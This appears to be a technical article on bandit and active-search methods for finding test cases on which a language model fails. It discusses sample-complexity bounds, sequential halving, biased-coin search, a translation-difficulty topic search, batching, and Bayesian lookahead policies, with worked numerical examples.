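For k = 1, the argument compares the real pool with one in which the m good cases are swapped with m of the others. Telling these pools apart takes about 1/ε² runs of the cases involved. There are about n/m − 1 separate groups of m cases to swap with, and the tester doesn't know which group is good, so the total is about (n/m)/ε². The factor of 1/64 makes the formula too loose for planning a budget, but the formula still shows how the number of runs grows.

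A method that reaches this rate must work without knowing m, and so without knowing how many cases to sample. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's algorithm draws random subsets of 2, 4, 8 and so on cases, up to the whole pool, and opens the larger subsets as the search goes on. It alternates among the open subsets, each time running the case with the highest upper confidence limit in that subset. Its expected number of runs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

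They tested the idea on data from a *New Yorker* caption contest, in which visitors had rated 9,061 captions for one cartoon about 155 times each. The simulation treated each caption's share of "funny" and "somewhat funny" votes as its true mean. For a wide range of ε, the subset method settled on a good caption several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB. LUCB needed several million samples to certify a caption at ε ≈ 0.32, more than the roughly 1.4 million votes the contest collected. In model testing, that certificate would mean only that the worst case in the pool fails at most 32 percentage points more often than the reported case.

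The version they simulated shares results between subsets and drops subsets that seem to do badly. Dropping subsets removes the guarantee on the number of runs, but the confidence limits remain valid. The subset method also has no rule for when to stop, so Katz-Samuels and Jamieson suggest running it alongside LUCB to give the user an early recommendation and eventually a certificate.

### Finding the case and confirming it

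With a threshold, the tester does have a natural time to stop, which is when the evidence shows that some case is above it. Kano and colleagues give a lower bound for this problem with pass-or-fail results. To find k cases above a threshold τ when the pool contains m of them, a reliable method needs on average at least

log(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1/kl(μᵢ, τ) − m/kl(μₖ, τ)

runs, where the sum covers the k cases with the highest failure rates. The number of cases in the pool does not appear. Suppose one case out of 10,000 fails on 20% of runs, the others never fail, and the threshold is 10%. At δ = 0.05 the bound is 29 runs, which would not even cover 0.3% of the pool. With three or more good cases in the pool, the bound for finding one of them is negative at this δ.

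The bound is so low because it counts only the runs needed to confirm a failing case, not those needed to find it. As δ goes to zero, confirmation takes up most of the runs and the bound becomes accurate, but at ordinary error levels most of the runs go into the search. Kano and colleagues' own algorithm, HDoC, has a guarantee that does grow with the size of the pool. The tester must choose between running the leading case again to confirm it and looking for another that might be easier to confirm, which they call a dilemma of confidence.

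Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, put both costs into one lower bound. Leaving out constants and a small correction, it is

log(1/δ)/(μ₁ − τ)² + (1/m) Σ 1/(μ₁ − μᵢ)²,

where the sum covers the cases below the threshold. The first term is for confirmation and the second for search. Only the confirmation term contains δ, so a tester who wants a smaller risk of error pays for extra runs of one candidate, not of the whole pool. Their algorithm takes advantage of this by searching with a loose error level until it has a candidate, then running only the candidate, with new results, under the strict one. If the candidate fails to qualify, the search resumes at a stricter level. When no case is above the threshold, this saving disappears, because the lower bound becomes a sum over all n cases, each multiplied by log(1/δ).

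The easiest case to find may take many runs to confirm. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 cases fail on 50% of runs, 950 fail on 11%, and the rest never fail, with the threshold again at 10%. Most of the cases above the threshold are 11% cases, but distinguishing one from a 10% case takes about 4,900 runs at δ = 0.05, while about five runs are enough for a 50% case. If the tester runs new cases once each, a 50% case will fail after about 400 runs on average, so setting aside the doubtful cases and continuing to look takes far fewer runs than confirming an 11% case.

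Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, show that this trade-off determines the number of runs required in general. For each j up to m, they add the runs needed to confirm the j-th best case to the runs needed to find one at least that good. The smallest of these sums is the number required, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds had matched this number closely only when the pool contained a single good case. The algorithm that achieves the new bound runs copies of the 2025 method in parallel on subsets of different sizes.

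### Why an untried case is the best choice

All these methods use the results so far to choose which case to run next. Doing so doesn't help in the simplest version of the tester's problem, where a failure is unmistakable, the result on one case gives no information about any other, and the tester has no reason beforehand to suspect one case more than another.

Let μ be the failure rate of a case picked at random from the pool. A case that the tester has never run fails with probability E[μ], the average failure rate. If it passes, the probability that it will fail on its second run is

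E[μ(1 − μ)] / E[1 − μ] = E[μ] − Var(μ)/(1 − E[μ]).

After a case passes, its chance of failing on the next run is always lower than E[μ], unless all cases have the same failure rate, because a pass is evidence that the case rarely or never fails. If 1% of cases fail on 20% of runs and the rest never fail, a new case has a 0.2% chance of failing. After one pass the chance drops to 0.16%, and after ten to 0.02%.

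Picking the best next run each time works here even over a long search, though it can be a bad plan in other problems. A case passes all of its first c runs with probability E[(1 − μ)ᶜ], which is at least (1 − E[μ])ᶜ by Jensen's inequality. The second expression is the probability that c different cases each pass one run. So for any number of runs, running a different case each time gives the tester the best chance of seeing a failure.

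This also explains why adaptive search gains nothing before the first failure. Until then every result is a pass, so any rule for choosing the next case amounts to a list the tester could have written before the first run. If the pool runs out, the best list goes through all the cases again.

The expected number of runs to the first failure is then 1/E[μ], as long as the pool is large enough. With 1% prevalence and a 20% failure rate, this is 1/(0.01 × 0.2) = 500 evaluations. Running every case 14 times before moving on would give a 95% chance of catching each bad one, but it would take about 1,450 evaluations to reach the first failure, nearly three times as many.

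If a tester runs the prompts in random order, the expected number of runs to the first failure depends only on the average failure rate, not on how the failures are spread over the cases. In Broadwater and Broadwater's AIRBench data, 7.54% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's were unsafe, so the tester should expect the first unsafe response after about 13 runs for Qwen and 160 for Gemma.

At the other extreme, suppose that only one case out of 10,000 fails, and it fails every time. A single passing run then rules a case out. The failing case is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the search takes about 5,000 evaluations on average. No rule for choosing cases can improve on this unless the tester knows something about the cases beforehand or can learn about one case from another's result.

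### When the judge raises false alarms

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. In the pool with 1% prevalence and a 20% failure rate, a run of a new case produces a real failure 0.2% of the time and a false flag 0.998% of the time. The first flag comes after only about 83 runs, but about five flags in six are false, so a tester who stops at the first flag will usually report a harmless case.

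Running some cases more than once is now worthwhile. A bad case gets a flag on 20.8% of its runs, counting both real failures and false alarms, and a harmless case gets one on 1%. A case with one flag therefore has about a 17% chance of being bad, compared with 1% for a new case. If its next run also gets a flag, the chance rises to 81%, and a third flag in a row raises it to 99%.

The best way to divide runs between new and flagged cases comes from a puzzle about coins. A bag contains infinitely many coins, a few of which are "heavy", meaning they come up heads more often than the others. The player has to find a heavy coin with as few tosses as possible. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, solved the puzzle for a player who knows both heads rates and the share of heavy coins. For each coin, the player keeps a likelihood ratio, the probability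 of the coin's results if it is heavy divided by their probability if it is not. The player always tosses the coin with the highest ratio and stops when one coin is heavy with probability at least 1 − δ.

A new coin has a ratio of 1, so the player drops any coin whose ratio falls below that. As *Anomaly Search Over Many Sequences With Switching Costs* (2023) notes in a review of earlier work, this cut-off is optimal whatever the two distributions, the prevalence and the tolerated error. In the tester's version, a flag multiplies a case's ratio by 20.8 and a clean run multiplies it by 0.8. The rule then works as follows:

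1. Run a new case once. If it passes, move on to another.
2. If it gets a flag, keep running it. Fourteen clean runs without another flag bring the ratio below 1, and the tester abandons the case.
3. Stop when the ratio reaches 1,881, at which point the case is bad with probability 95%. Three flags are enough if there were no more than seven clean runs among them.

This takes about 580 evaluations on average, only 80 more than with a perfect judge, because only about one case in 80 gets extra runs. Without adaptive choices, the tester has to run every case the same number of times. The best such plan with at most a 5% risk of reporting a harmless case runs every case 13 times and reports the first with at least three flags. That takes about 2,350 evaluations.

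Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* that this advantage grows as bad cases become rarer. A plan with a fixed number of runs per case needs more evaluations than the best adaptive rule by a factor on the order of log(1/π), where π is the prevalence of bad cases. Their lower bound for any method is about 450 evaluations in this example, so the adaptive rule leaves little room for improvement. In one of their motivating examples, the SETI Institute searches for extraterrestrial intelligence by measuring the energy at a given star and frequency up to five times, moving on as soon as one measurement is below a threshold.

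False flags and missed failures affect the search differently. If the judge misses half of the real failures but never flags a clean run, it flags 10% of runs on the bad cases instead of 20%. The search then takes 1,000 evaluations instead of 500, but testing a new case is still always the best choice.

The figure of 580 assumes that the judge's false flags are independent from run to run. If the judge misreads a harmless case the same way every time, the rule will report it as a failure with high confidence. Rerunning the case won't catch this mistake, so the tester needs a different check, especially when there are many finds to confirm.

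### When the tester doesn't know the rates

The coin rule needs three numbers that a tester rarely has: the prevalence, the failure rate of a bad case and the judge's false-flag rate. An error in the prevalence mostly affects how much the tester can trust the result. If the tester assumes 1% when it is really 0.1%, a case that reaches the stopping point may have only a 65% chance of being bad instead of 95%. Malloy and colleagues therefore advise guessing low, which makes the search slightly longer but keeps the error rate down.

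Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) show in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* that estimating the numbers first can take a very large number of evaluations. With one run per case, a pool with no bad cases and a judge that wrongly flags 1.2% of clean runs would produce the same results as the example, where 1.2% of runs get a flag. Only repeated runs of the same case can distinguish the two pools. Jamieson, Haas and Recht prove that when good and bad cases have similar rates, a plan that first gives each case a fixed number of runs to find out whether bad cases exist needs on the order of the square of the number of evaluations that an adaptive search needs.

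That result doesn't apply directly to the example here, because for coins the theorem requires the two heads rates to be close together and not too near zero, and 1% and 20.8% are far apart. Jamieson and colleagues find that when the two kinds are easy to tell apart, detecting a rare one is about as hard as coming across one. So not knowing the rates matters less when a tester is looking for rare but striking failures than when they are looking for a slight rise in the failure rate.

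Their own algorithm does not need the estimate. It starts with a small budget and tries several guesses about the pool, from a few bad cases that are easy to recognise to many that are hard to recognise. With each successive guess, it runs fewer cases more times each. If none of the searches succeeds, it increases the budget and tries again. Jamieson and colleagues prove in *The Power of Adaptivity in Identifying Statistical Alternatives*, the published version of the work, that the expected number of runs is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound for a player who knows all the rates.

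The coin model suits a tester who can generate unlimited new test cases. It also works for a fixed pool if each "new coin" is a case drawn at random from the pool, and it is particularly useful when the tester has fewer runs than cases. Jamieson and colleagues point out that the usual bandit algorithms start by running every arm once, so with fewer runs than arms they do no better than picking at random.

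### When adaptive search pays

Choosing cases adaptively helps when an inconclusive result can make rerunning a case more promising than trying a new one. The result could be a flag that may be false, or a real failure if the tester needs a case whose failure rate is above a threshold and one failure doesn't prove that it is. If the harmless cases in the last example really did fail on 1% of runs, and the tester only cared about cases that fail on at least 10%, the calculation would be the same as with false flags.

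A judge that gives a graded score can also make adaptive search worthwhile. Suppose the tester is looking for a leaked password, and on one run the model reveals only the first few characters. A yes-or-no judge marks this as a pass, which makes the case look less worth running again. If partial leaks are more common in cases that sometimes leak the whole password, the case has become more promising, and a tester who sees the score can run it again.

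The tester's prior suspicions, by contrast, improve the search without making it adaptive. If the tester thinks requests in Polish are more likely to succeed, those should come earlier in the list, but with a perfect judge and unstructured cases, the tester can still write the whole list before starting.

The same is true when cases take a lot of effort to set up. Suppose that preparing a new scenario for an AI agent takes as much effort as ten runs, and that 1% of the scenarios fail on 20% of runs. The most efficient plan is to run each scenario about seven times before preparing the next, which takes a total effort equal to about 2,150 runs, compared with 5,500 if each scenario is run once. The tester repeats each scenario only because a new one takes so much effort to prepare, and can fix the number of repeats in advance.

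Links between cases change this most. If a pass on one request makes similar requests less likely to fail, the tester can learn where not to look from passes alone. With yes-or-no results and a perfect judge, the tester could in principle still work out the best list in advance, because only one history is possible before the first failure. But after that failure, the best next case is probably a similar one, so the choice depends on where the failure occurred.

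## Dividing a fixed budget of evaluations

A tester with a fixed budget of T evaluations uses them all, then names the test case that seems to fail most often. Unlike a fixed-confidence search, this method doesn't guarantee a limit on the probability that the choice is wrong, because the known bounds on that probability depend on failure rates that the tester never learns exactly.

### Uniform allocation and the hardness of a pool

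The simplest method, uniform allocation, runs every case equally often and picks the one with the highest observed failure rate. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) describes this as the best plan when there are only two cases. With K cases, the probability of picking the wrong one shrinks roughly as exp(−cTΔ²/K), where c is a constant, T is the total number of runs, and Δ is the gap in failure rate between the worst case and the runner-up. Uniform allocation gives a case that never fails as many runs as one that fails almost as often as the worst.

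Two numbers measure how hard the search is for a method that adapts:

H₁ = Σ 1/Δᵢ² and H₂ = max over i of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎².

Here Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the gap of the case with the i-th highest failure rate, and by convention the case with the highest rate has the same gap as the runner-up. H₁ is at least H₂ and at most log(2K) times H₂. Either one gives the rough order of magnitude of the budget a good method needs.

Suppose that one of 1,000 cases fails on 20% of runs, a second fails on 15%, and the rest never fail. H₁ is then 25,750, while K/Δ², the corresponding number for uniform allocation, is 400,000. A method that quickly drops the 998 clean cases could therefore need about a sixteenth of the budget that uniform allocation needs. If the second case also never failed, both numbers would be 25,000 and the theory would predict no gain from adapting.

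### UCB-E and successive rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos propose two adaptive methods. The first, UCB-E (upper confidence bound exploration), gives each case a score equal to its observed failure rate plus √(a/s), where s is the number of times the tester has run it. The tester always runs the case with the highest score. A larger a spreads the runs more evenly. With the best setting their proof allows, a = (25/36)(T − K)/H₁, the error probability is at most

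2TK exp(−(T − K)/(18H₁)).

But this setting depends on H₁, which the tester doesn't know. If *a* is too small, the worst case may pass its first few runs and never be run again. If *a* is very large, UCB-E becomes uniform allocation.

The second method, successive rejects, has no setting to choose. It works in K − 1 phases:

1. In phase k, run every remaining case until each has had (T − K)/(L(K + 1 − k)) runs in total, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).
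2. Drop the case with the lowest observed failure rate, choosing at random among ties.
3. Repeat until one case is left, and name it.

Its error probability is at most

(K(K − 1)/2) exp(−(T − K)/(L H₂)).

The proof bounds the chance that the method drops the worst case in phase k. At least one of the k cases with the lowest failure rates is still in the pool at that point, so the worst case can be dropped only if its observed failure rate is no higher than that case's. This is unlikely if both have had enough runs, given the gap between their true failure rates. The phase lengths ensure that they have, since the last few cases, which are usually the hardest to tell apart, get the most runs.

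Audibert and colleagues simulated seven pools of 4 to 30 arms, mostly with budgets close to H₁. Successive rejects made far fewer errors than uniform allocation. A version of UCB-E that estimates the hardness as it goes made even fewer errors in every pool, though they had no proof that it always would. The arms' means ranged from 12.5% to 50%, so the simulations don't cover rare failures.

### Sequential halving

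*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, which takes ten rounds for a pool of 1,024 cases, compared with 1,023 phases when dropping one case at a time. The tester divides the budget equally among the rounds. In each round, the tester runs all remaining cases equally often and then drops the half with the lowest observed failure rates. The error probability is at most about exp(−T/H₂), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

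A tester who would accept a case almost as bad as the worst can expect more from the same method. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, bound the probability that the case the method names has a failure rate more than ε below the worst case's. Their measure of hardness is divided by the number of cases within ε/2 of the worst, so twenty equally bad cases make the search about twenty times easier. In the earlier pool of 10,000, where 20 cases fail on 5% of runs, the hardness falls from 4 million to 200,000. But the bound holds only for budgets on the order of 4 million evaluations or more, and the tester has 20,000.

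When the budget is too small to run every case, Zhao and colleagues draw random subsets of the cases, an idea from Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, and run sequential halving on each subset. This variant beat existing methods on data from cartoon caption contests.

The tester must set T before the first run of either elimination method, which is awkward if they might later get money for more runs. They can restart with double the budget each time, but that discards the earlier results. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) describes Almost Tracking, a method that needs no budget in advance, eliminates no arms and keeps every result.

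### The cost of not knowing the hardness

In the fixed-confidence problem, a method can adapt to the hardness of the pool at almost no extra cost when δ is small. Many researchers expected the same with a fixed budget, so that some method would achieve an error probability of about exp(−T/H₁) in every pool. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no such method exists. For any method, there is at least one pool in which the error probability is at least

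(1/6) exp(−400T/(log(K) H)),

where H is H₁ without the worst case's own term. Leaving out constants, a guarantee for every pool therefore takes log K times as many evaluations as the researchers had hoped, a factor of about 7 for 1,000 cases. Successive rejects achieves this rate, so up to constants no method can improve on its worst-case guarantee.

The proof uses K nearly identical pools that differ in hardness. In pool i, case i has a raised failure rate that makes it the worst. The tester doesn't know in advance which pool is real, so it must run each case enough times to show whether that case's rate is raised. To meet the hoped-for guarantee, the cases together would need about log K times the budget, so at least one gets too few runs.

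This result describes how errors shrink when the budget is very large. For 1,000 cases, the theorem's conditions require a budget of about five trillion evaluations, and the failure rates in the proof lie between 25% and 75%. The result shows that no method adapts perfectly to every pool, but it doesn't help a tester choose a method for 20,000 runs.

### When halving discards the failing case

Suppose a tester has 1,024 cases and 10,240 evaluations. One case fails on 20% of runs, the others never fail, and the judge makes no mistakes. Sequential halving uses 1,024 evaluations in each of its ten rounds, so every case gets one run in the first round. The bad case passes that run 80% of the time, which ties it with all the others. If the method breaks ties at random, it then drops the bad case half the time, so the search has a 40% chance of losing the bad case in the first round.

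If the bad case survives, it gets two runs in the second round, four in the third, and so on. After one failure, its observed failure rate is higher than any other case's, so the method keeps it to the end. Adding up the rounds gives a 44% chance of finding it. If the method compared cases using only the latest round's results, the chance would be 29%, because a failure in an early round would not count in later ones.

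| Method | Chance of finding the bad case |
|---|---|
| Ten runs of every case | 89% |
| UCB-E | 89% |
| Successive rejects | 57% |
| Sequential halving | 44% |

Running every case ten times misses the failure only if the bad case passes all ten runs, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. UCB-E does equally well for any value of its parameter *a*. While every case has only passes, the one with the fewest runs has the highest score, so the method cycles through the pool until a run fails. No method can do noticeably better here, because a pass is never a reason to prefer a case over one with fewer runs.

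The elimination methods do worse because they drop cases for passing long before passes provide much evidence. Sequential halving uses half of its budget on the last 32 cases, which have already had 31 runs each. Those additional runs would be useful if other cases had failure rates close to the highest one, but none do in this pool.

The tester can't learn this from the error bounds. For successive rejects, the bound guarantees an error probability below 5% only with a budget of about 2.9 million evaluations, but running every case 14 times, for a total of 14,336 evaluations, is enough. Like the margin in successive elimination, the bound allows for failure rates near 50%.

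The comparison reverses when the judge scores each output for severity instead of marking it pass or fail. Suppose the scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad case has an average score of 1 while all the others average 0. After one run each, the bad case is in the top half about 84% of the time, compared with 60% in the pass-or-fail example. Sequential halving now finds it about 76% of the time, even using only the latest round's scores. Running every case ten times finds it only 47% of the time, because one of the 1,023 harmless cases will often have a high average by luck.

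A tester with a pass-or-fail judge should therefore avoid eliminating cases until each has had enough runs to show a failure. In this example, giving every case the 14 runs it needs would exceed the whole budget.

### A search over thousands of topics

The largest test of these ideas on language models uses graded scores. In *Searching for Difficult-to-Translate Test Examples at Scale* (2025), Xu, Zouhar and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich looked for the topics that machine translation systems handle worst. They had a language model divide five broad subjects, such as law and business, into increasingly narrow topics, and kept about 3,200 as arms. For every topic, a model with access to Google Search collected 25 English texts of 20 to 40 words each.

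Each pull drew one text from a topic. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translated it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the translations from 0 to 100. The text's difficulty was 100 minus the average score. The goal was to find the topic or ten topics with the highest average difficulty when translating into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian.

The best method was a version of epsilon-greedy. With probability ε = 0.7, it tries a topic it has never sampled. Otherwise, it draws another text from the topic with the highest average so far. Xu and colleagues compared it with random sampling and with a greedy method that first samples every topic once. They rejected upper-confidence methods because these also have to sample every topic first, which takes most of the evaluations.

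By about 4,500 draws, fewer than two per topic on average, the best methods had found topics almost as difficult as the hardest in the pool. Using every text would take 80,000 draws, so this is 6% of the total. The next table gives each method's estimate of the average difficulty of the ten topics it chose, followed by a separate measurement of the same average.

| Method | After 3,000 draws: estimated, actual | After 6,000 draws: estimated, actual |
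|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 21.6, 19.7 | 24.0, 24.0 |
| Greedy without a cap | 40.1, 15.1 | 22.7, 22.7 |
| Greedy on 10% of the topics | 18.0, 18.0 | 18.3, 18.3 |
| Random sampling | 40.1, 15.1 | 35.8, 16.6 |

The ten hardest topics in the pool had an average difficulty of 24.6. Random sampling overestimated the difficulty of the topics it chose by about 20 points, because with one or two texts per topic, the highest averages mostly come from topics that happened to produce a difficult text. Epsilon-greedy avoids this by drawing again from any topic that looks difficult. The exact match after 6,000 draws probably means epsilon-greedy had used nearly all 25 texts in each of its ten topics. The list of "hardest" topics is also based on averages of about 25 texts per topic, so some topics may be on it partly by luck.

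The second row shows why the other methods cap the number of texts they draw from any one topic. Without a cap, a greedy search can keep drawing from a topic with a high average instead of better ones. The greedy search's result stayed at 22.7 from 5,000 to 6,000 draws. A cap makes the search move on once it has a good estimate of a topic's average, which is especially important when the tester wants ten topics rather than one.

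The team then repeated the search with factual questions, in a pool of 5,160 subject areas with 25 subtopics each, or about 130,000 subtopics. Each subject area was an arm, and each pull tested a question from one of its subtopics. Epsilon-greedy found areas about as difficult as the hardest ones after exploring 10% of the subtopics, an average of fewer than three per area.

Xu and colleagues estimate that epsilon-greedy reaches a difficulty of 19.7 for $104, while random sampling reaches only 18.2 for $10,403. But the figures for the largest budgets come from simulated topics, and the simulated pool must be much bigger than the real one. At the same price per request, using all 80,000 real texts would cost about $416, and 5,000 draws with epsilon-greedy would cost about $26. The saving in the real pool is therefore closer to 16-fold than 100-fold. Of the $104, $87 goes to finding texts on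 the web, which a tester with a ready-made set of prompts would not need to do.

A more serious concern is the judge, Gemini, which scored all the translations but also collected the texts and translated some of them. If it misjudges translations on certain topics, the search will favour those topics. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a topic may stand out only because of scoring errors. They also checked the results with MetricX, a separate automated metric, but the paper gives the starting MetricX score as 8.03 in one place and 3.56 in another, so it is hard to tell how much the check supports the results. The hardest topic, the difference between prison and jail, does seem plausible, because German has one everyday word for both, *Gefängnis*.

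The hardest topics were similar for different systems. Out of about 3,200 topics, Gemini's ten hardest ranked about 10th on average for Google Translate and 31st for Gemma 3. A tester who has searched one model could therefore start with its hardest topics when searching the next.

Xu and colleagues also tried a contextual bandit, which uses results from similar topics, with similarity measured by keyword overlap. If a topic has no results of its own but at least two similar topics do, the method predicts its difficulty from theirs, and it can skip a topic if the similar ones are all easy. The contextual bandit did not beat epsilon-greedy. Shared keywords may be a poor guide to which texts are difficult to translate, and a prediction saves little when one draw per topic is already informative.

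The study shows that a simple rule can search thousands of arms with fewer than two pulls each when every pull gives a graded score and the topics differ widely. It doesn't show that the same rule would find rare failures. With a pass-or-fail judge and a failure rate of 1%, most topics would average zero after two pulls, and the greedy step couldn't tell them apart.

### Running evaluations in parallel

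The methods also differ in how many times the tester has to wait for results. Suppose each evaluation is an agent task lasting half an hour. Running 10,240 of them one after another would take 213 days. With enough computers, sequential halving would take five hours, since it needs ten batches, and uniform allocation would take half an hour.

Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, study how few batches a method can use without needing many more evaluations. In their model, the tester decides how many times to run each case in a batch and sees no results until the batch is finished. They work with fixed confidence rather than a fixed budget. Their answer depends on T*, the characteristic time from Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound, and on T_min, the characteristic time of the easiest pool on which the method must be efficient.

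The algorithm first runs all cases equally often, in batches, until it has estimated the failure rates well enough. In a final phase, it divides the runs according to Track-and-Stop's shares. The number of batches grows as log(T*/T_min), so a pool that is 100 times harder adds about 4.6 to the logarithm. If the tester knows T* beforehand, five batches are enough.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of batches that grows almost as fast, for methods whose number of evaluations stays close to the minimum. This bound is weak at ordinary sizes. For example, when T* is 100 times T_min, it is less than one batch, so it doesn't rule out a method with fewer batches than theirs. An earlier algorithm, Tri-BBAI, always uses three batches, but its guarantee on the number of evaluations holds only as δ goes to zero.

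The number of batches matters least when a tester is looking for a first failure with a perfect judge and unstructured cases. The order of the runs is then fixed in advance, so the only wasted runs are those already in progress when the failure appears, at most 499 in a batch of 500. Batching is a bigger disadvantage in active search, where each result can change which case is worth running next.

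## Active search with a probability model of the cases

Suppose a tester can check five more test cases, chosen from two kinds. Some are isolated cases, each of which makes the model fail with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Another ten are rewordings of a single request. With probability 0.25, all ten make the model fail, and otherwise none of them does. As usual in active search, one check shows for certain whether a case makes the model fail.

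A tester who always picks the case most likely to fail never touches the group, and expects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 failures. It is better to start with one of the ten. If it fails, the tester runs four more from the group and ends up with five failures. If it passes, the other nine would pass too, so the tester uses the remaining four checks on isolated cases. The expected number of failures is

0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 4 × 0.3 = 2.15.

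The first check is slightly less likely to find a failure, but its result settles nine other cases as well.

### The Bayesian optimal policy

Garnett and colleagues derive the best plan for any pool, given a probability model of the cases. Let D be the results so far and p(x | D) the probability that an untested case x is a target, given those results. Most of the experiments below use a nearest-neighbour rule, which in its simplest form is

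p(x | D) = (γ + targets among x's tested neighbours) / (1 + number of tested neighbours).

The neighbours are the 50 or 100 cases most similar to x, and γ is the probability that a case with no tested neighbours fails. Garnett and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so a case's probability of failing rises to 0.55 if its only tested neighbour failed and drops to 0.05 if that neighbour passed.

Let Vₖ(D) be the expected number of further targets when k checks remain and the tester uses them in the best possible way. With one check left there is nothing to plan for, so V₁(D) is simply the highest p(x | D) in the pool. With more than one left,

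Vₖ(D) = max over x of [ p(x | D) + p(x | D) Vₖ₋₁(D, x fails) + (1 − p(x | D)) Vₖ₋₁(D, x passes) ].

This is a Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a search from the values of the shorter searches that could follow its first step. The immediate term, p(x | D), is the chance that x is a target. The future term is the average value of the remaining search once the result on x is known. In the example, a case from the group has an immediate term of 0.25 and a future term of 1.90, for a total of 2.15. An isolated case has a lower total of about 1.98, from an immediate term of 0.30 and a future term of about 1.68, so the case from the group is the better choice.

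Researchers call the two terms exploitation and exploration. In many search methods, the user must set the balance between them, but here the equation and the number of checks left determine it.

Solving the equation exactly is impractical for all but the shortest searches. For each of n cases, the tester has to consider both possible results, then every choice that could follow each result, and so on. For k checks, the number of steps grows as (2n)ᵏ, which is about 3 × 10²¹ for 10,000 cases and five checks.

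### One-step and two-step lookahead

The usual shortcut is to plan as if fewer checks remained. One-step lookahead treats every check as the last and picks the case with the highest probability, which is greedy search. Two-step lookahead plans as if two checks remained. In the example, it gives a case from the group a value of 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.725 and an isolated case a value of 0.6, so it correctly picks the case from the group.

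Two-step lookahead makes the wrong choice if the group's probability of failing is only 0.1. The group's value then drops to 0.47, below 0.6. Starting with the group is still the better plan for five checks, with 1.58 expected failures against 1.5. Two-step lookahead starts with the group only if its probability of failing is above about 0.18, whereas the best plan does so at anything above 0.08. The thresholds differ because two-step lookahead counts at most two failures from a group that could supply five.

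Garnett and colleagues prove that a shorter lookahead can do worse than a longer one by an arbitrarily large factor. Their proof uses pools like one in which many pairs of cases each fail together with probability 1%, and many groups of 1,000 each fail together with probability 0.99%. Two-step lookahead counts at most two members of a group, so it chooses the pairs for their slightly higher probability and finds about 20 targets in 1,000 checks. Three-step lookahead counts a third member, which is enough to make it choose the large groups, and it finds about 900.

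However, each extra step of lookahead greatly increases the computing time. On a pool of 38,079 research papers, Garnett and colleagues measured 166 seconds for a two-step decision, and estimated 146 days for three steps and 30,500 years for four. They reduced these times to 0.2 seconds, 15 seconds and 12 minutes by skipping any paper whose probability was too low for it to be the best choice. This pruning works if a negative result never raises another item's probability and there is a known limit on how far a given number of positive results can raise it. The nearest-neighbour rule meets both conditions. Even with pruning, looking ahead 500 steps is infeasible.

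### Efficient nonmyopic search

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, simplify the problem differently. Their method, usually called ENS, takes the whole remaining budget into account but assumes that, after the next result, the tester will use all the other checks at once. The best choice for those k − 1 checks is then the k − 1 cases with the highest probabilities, and the expected number of targets among them is the sum of those probabilities. Writing this sum as Sₖ₋₁, the method picks the case with the highest value of

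p(x | D) + p(x | D) Sₖ₋₁(D, x fails) + (1 − p(x | D)) Sₖ₋₁(D, x passes).

This is the Bellman equation with V replaced by S on the right-hand side, which removes the recursion. In the example, a case from the group scores 2.15 and an isolated case scores 1.5. The first score is exact, but the second is too low because a tester who starts with an isolated case could still switch to the group afterwards, for a total of 1.98. In general, the method undervalues anything the tester could learn after the next check. Its scores are exact if the remaining cases are independent given the result of that check, and it always makes the best choice when only two checks are left.

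Jiang and colleagues compare ENS with two-step lookahead on 500 random points in a square, where the targets are the points near the centre or a corner. Each search started from one known target at the centre and could check 200 points. Two-step lookahead mostly found the targets around the centre. ENS explored the edge of the central cluster and some of the corners, left many of the points most likely to be targets until the end, and found about 40 more targets than two-step lookahead.

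Testing the likely targets later does no harm if the tester is sure to get the whole budget. If someone might stop the search early, the tester should plan for a smaller budget.

### Results on drugs, alloys and research papers

The largest experiments simulate drug screening with 120 searches, each for compounds that bind to a particular biological target, such as a protein. Each pool held 200 to 1,488 active compounds and 100,000 presumed inactive ones. Jiang and colleagues ran every search with two "fingerprints", ECFP4 and GpiDAPH3, which encode a compound's chemical features in different ways to measure similarity. They also searched 118,678 alloys for the 4% that can form metallic glass, and 39,788 computer science papers for the 5.5% that had appeared at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The table shows the average number of targets found.

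| Search | Checks | Greedy | Two-step | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, ECFP4 | 500 | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 500 | 255 | 261 | 276 |
| Alloys | 900 | 798 | 802 | 815 |
| NIPS papers | 500 | 141 | 155 | 189 |

Picking at random would have found at most about seven active compounds, 36 alloys or 28 papers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using a probability model, which even greedy search does. Looking further ahead finds only 2% more targets than greedy search among the alloys, where almost nine in ten greedy picks are already targets, but about a third more among the papers, where most greedy picks miss.

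In the drug searches, the choice of fingerprint mattered more than the choice of policy. Greedy search with ECFP4 found more compounds than ENS with GpiDAPH3. A tester should probably work on the measure of similarity between test cases before adding lookahead.

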